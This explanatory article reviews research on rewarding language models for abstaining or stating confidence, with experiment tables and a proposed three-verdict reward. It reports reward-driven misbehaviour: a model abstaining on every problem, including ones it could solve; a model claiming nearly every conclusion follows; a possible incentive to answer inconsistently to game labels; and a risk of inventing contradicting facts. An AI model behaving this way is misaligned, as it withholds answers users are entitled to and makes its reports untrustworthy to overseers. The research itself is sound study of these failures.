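Pan and colleagues also describe a method by Jiayun Wu and colleagues that is closer to the proposal for benchmarks. The user specifies a threshold t, and the reward for abstaining is 2t − 1. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above t.

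### When abstention takes over

A reward that pays for accurate abstention on each question may still teach a model to abstain on all of them. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this in November 2026 with Qwen2.5-1.5B and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer cost λ. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right. If the model treated all problems alike, abstaining would become the better choice at

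λ* = 0.701/0.299 = 2.34.

They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties on both sides of this value and tested it on 500 new problems:

| Penalty λ | Compared with 2.34 | Chance of being right at which answering pays | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | One quarter | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 times | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 times | 75% | about 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 times | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

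Before training, the model had abstained on 2% of the problems. At the highest penalty, it abstained on every problem it had previously solved in all eight tries, although answering would almost certainly have earned the full reward. At penalties below 2.34, it kept answering most problems on which its success rate was too low to justify answering. The model's decision to abstain followed its overall success rate much more than its chance of solving the particular problem.

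A likely reason is that training on one question also changes the replies to others. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this on logic puzzles, where the model had to state whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules. An update on one puzzle initially moved the verdict on every other puzzle by almost the same amount. If the same happens with "I don't know", training on the many problems where abstaining earns more reward than answering can also make the model abstain on problems where it doesn't.

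The run at a penalty of 2.93 should also have ended in abstention, since the penalty was above the threshold, but the model was getting better at maths too. Within 40 steps, more than 75% of its attempted answers in training were right, so answering again had a higher expected reward than abstaining. This is the race in the paper's title, in which the model's answers must improve before it stops giving them. At a penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached 77% and 80% in the two runs, but it had to reach 90% for answering to be better than abstaining. The model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80, which left no answers for the reward to strengthen.

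At 2.93, the model also abstained mostly on problems it was less likely to solve. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight tries and on 1% of the others. This suggests that the model can judge its own chances to some extent, but the evidence comes from one run of one small model.

In the logic puzzles, training rewarded the model for claiming without proof that a conclusion follows, even when the claim was wrong. It rewarded the model for correctly saying that a conclusion does not follow only if the model also listed every conclusion that does. When the reward for the list was too small, the model claimed that nearly every conclusion follows. But in ten models that had done this, a probe fitted before training still distinguished puzzles whose conclusion follows from those whose conclusion does not, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The reward had changed the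 models' answers without removing this distinction from their hidden states. Nobody has shown the same for a model that has learned to answer "I don't know" to everything.

The puzzle experiments also suggest a remedy. Models trained first with a generous reward for correct work, and later with a stricter one, gave far more honest verdicts than models trained with the stricter reward from the start. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it as the model improves. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this on GSM8K.

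### Paying a model to name what is missing

Asking a model for a reason makes "I don't know" harder to overuse. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that defines x by cos(arctan(x)) = x and then asks for x² + y. A good reply should point out that the problem never defines y.

They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked examples. In the next stage they used GRPO on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, with these rewards:

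| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

A second language model compared each explanation with a reference. Every reply in the required format also earned 1 point.

On a test of about 2,900 questions from several subjects, the model abstained on 68% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and also gave the right explanation on 55%, up from under 1%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%, while its "I don't know" replies to them rose only from 19% to 20%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model from 2025, abstained on 52% of the unanswerable questions and gave the right explanation on 47%.

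The model learned to explain mostly from the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning alone brought the rate of correct explanations to 37%, while reinforcement learning without it reached only 9%. Using both stages without rewarding explanations brought the rate to 50%, and adding that reward raised it by about 5 points.

The penalty for abstaining on answerable questions had a larger effect. Without it, the model abstained on 82% of the unanswerable questions but also on 36% of the answerable ones, and accuracy dropped to 46%.

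The reward in *Abstain-R1* teaches a model to recognise defective questions and respond "I don't know", rather than to admit its own ignorance. If a question has an answer that the model cannot find, "I don't know" loses a point and a wrong answer scores 0. Suppose the model has no chance of finding the answer and assigns probability u to the question being unanswerable. Guessing scores 0, and abstaining with the right explanation scores u − (1 − u) on average, so abstaining scores higher only if u is above 0.5.

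Some of the unanswerable questions have false premises. For these, the verdict "I don't know" is misleading, because the model should know that the premise is false. The explanation, which is worth 0.7 of the 1 point, can still correct the premise. Liang and colleagues therefore reward distinguishing missing information from a false premise, but only in the explanation.

### Rewards for a stated probability

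A model can also state how likely its answer is to be right. Bottman and Oblomkov describe work by Mehul Damani and colleagues that adds a Brier score for this probability to the reward for a correct answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If q is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the simplest reward of this kind is

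R = y − (q − y)².

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. A model that states a probability of 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while one that states 0.9 earns −0.27. In general, if the chance of being right is c and the model states q, the average penalty c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² is smallest when q equals c, so stating the true probability earns the most. The average reward is then c², which rises with c, so the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, y, the model could do equally well by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating a probability of 0.

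A model never needs to abstain under this reward, because even a guess at a birthday with a stated probability of 1/365 earns slightly more than 0. The user or a surrounding program can then decide how probable an answer must be to accept it, and can set a different threshold for each purpose. But Kalai and colleagues note that stating such probabilities can sound unnatural.

A calibration reward doesn't teach a model to distinguish not knowing a claim from knowing it is false either. If 2% of birthplace claims like these are true, a model earns the full calibration reward by assigning a probability of 0.02 to both "Obama was born in Chicago" and "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland", without reporting that it has evidence only about Obama's birthplace.

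### Abstention without training a model to abstain

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues, whose retraining of TruthRL had little effect on how often it answered, proposed a method called TAPS. It trains a model only to answer correctly and leaves the decision to abstain to a separate confidence score. The reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so the model learns to guess whenever it is unsure. A second program, which could be a probe that predicts correctness from the model's hidden states, then withholds answers whose score is too low.

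To compare methods fairly, researchers measure selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. If a method abstains on 30 of them, including 25 the model would have gotten wrong, 15 errors remain among 70 answers, so choosing which questions to skip lowers the risk from 40% to 21%. If training also corrects a net 5 of the remaining answers, 10 errors are left, and the better answers lower the risk to 14% at the same coverage.

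When Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects in this way, TruthRL was no better than semantic entropy at choosing which answers to withhold, so its lower risk came from better answers. Across the nine combinations of model and question set, the starting model had got 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong. The figure was 84.6% when semantic entropy was applied to the starting model.

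TAPS gets the same kind of improvement without teaching the model to abstain. The average risks with a probe as the confidence score were:

| At the coverage of | Risk of that method | Starting model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (abstention reward 0) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, which adjusts the reward during training | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

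TAPS has a large advantage over R-Tuning and UCPO. Its advantage over the three versions of TruthRL averages 1.5 percentage points, all from one model, Qwen3-8B, where it is about 5 points. On the other two models, TAPS had a slightly higher risk than TruthRL. Its more dependable advantage is that a developer can change the threshold at any time, while each model trained with TruthRL has only one level of coverage.

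Training for accuracy often weakened the models' own signs of uncertainty, especially in Llama 3.1 8B, so older confidence scores became less reliable. A probe fitted to the trained model's hidden states largely avoided this problem. But without the second program, the model guesses at every question. The experiments also used only factual questions with known answers, so they do not test how the method handles a false premise. When the program withholds an answer, the user learns that the answer was probably wrong, but not whether the model lacked information or the question made a false assumption.

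### What a reward for three verdicts would need

Apart from the reward for explanations in *Abstain-R1*, none of these rewards is given for distinguishing "false" from "unknown". They depend on whether an answer is right, which is not enough to teach the distinction. The claims about Obama and Johnston have the same probability, so any such reward favours the same verdict for both, and a higher penalty only moves the threshold for both.

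To reward the right distinction, the payoff must also depend on whether the model can settle the claim. These numbers are one possibility:

| Claim | "True" | "False" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the model can settle it | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| False, and the model can settle it | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| True, but the model cannot settle it | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| False, but the model cannot settle it | −3 | −1 | 1 |

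The important change is in the last row, where "False" happens to be right but earns less than "I don't know" because the model had no basis for calling the claim false. The −1 for abstaining on a claim the model can settle has the same purpose as the penalty in *Abstain-R1*.

Suppose the model can settle half of the claims and judges all of those correctly, and 98% of the rest are false. The next table gives the average rewards for three strategies. The reward based only on truth pays 1 for a right verdict, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know":

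| Strategy | Reward based only on truth | Reward from the table above |
|---|---|---|
| "False" to every claim it cannot settle | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| "I don't know" to every claim it cannot settle | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "I don't know" to every claim | 0 | 0 |

The reward based only on truth favours the closed-world strategy, and the other reward favours accurate reports. A dataset in which half of the unsettled claims are true would also discourage denial, since answering "false" would then lose 1 point on average. But that works only while the model cannot tell which claims are more likely to be false. It could guess that a specific claim about an unknown person's birthplace is false, for example, because most such claims are.

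The hard part is deciding which claims to label as ones the model can settle. The labels have to account for general knowledge, or the reward would penalize a model for denying that Wilson Brown is 400 years old. They also go out of date as training changes what the model can recall. If developers based the labels on the model's current answers, the model could earn more reward by answering inconsistently, because the claims would then be labeled unsettled and "I don't know" would be rewarded. Labels from a frozen copy of the model avoid that incentive, but developers would have to replace the copy from time to time.

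Evidence could replace some of these labels. In Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, the model was rewarded for a negative verdict only if it also gave a complete list of what follows from the rules, which a program could check. Similarly, a model could be rewarded for answering "false" only if it gave a fact that contradicts the claim, such as Obama's birth in Honolulu. The model would have no such fact for Johnston, but it could invent one, so the reward would work only if the checker could detect invented facts.
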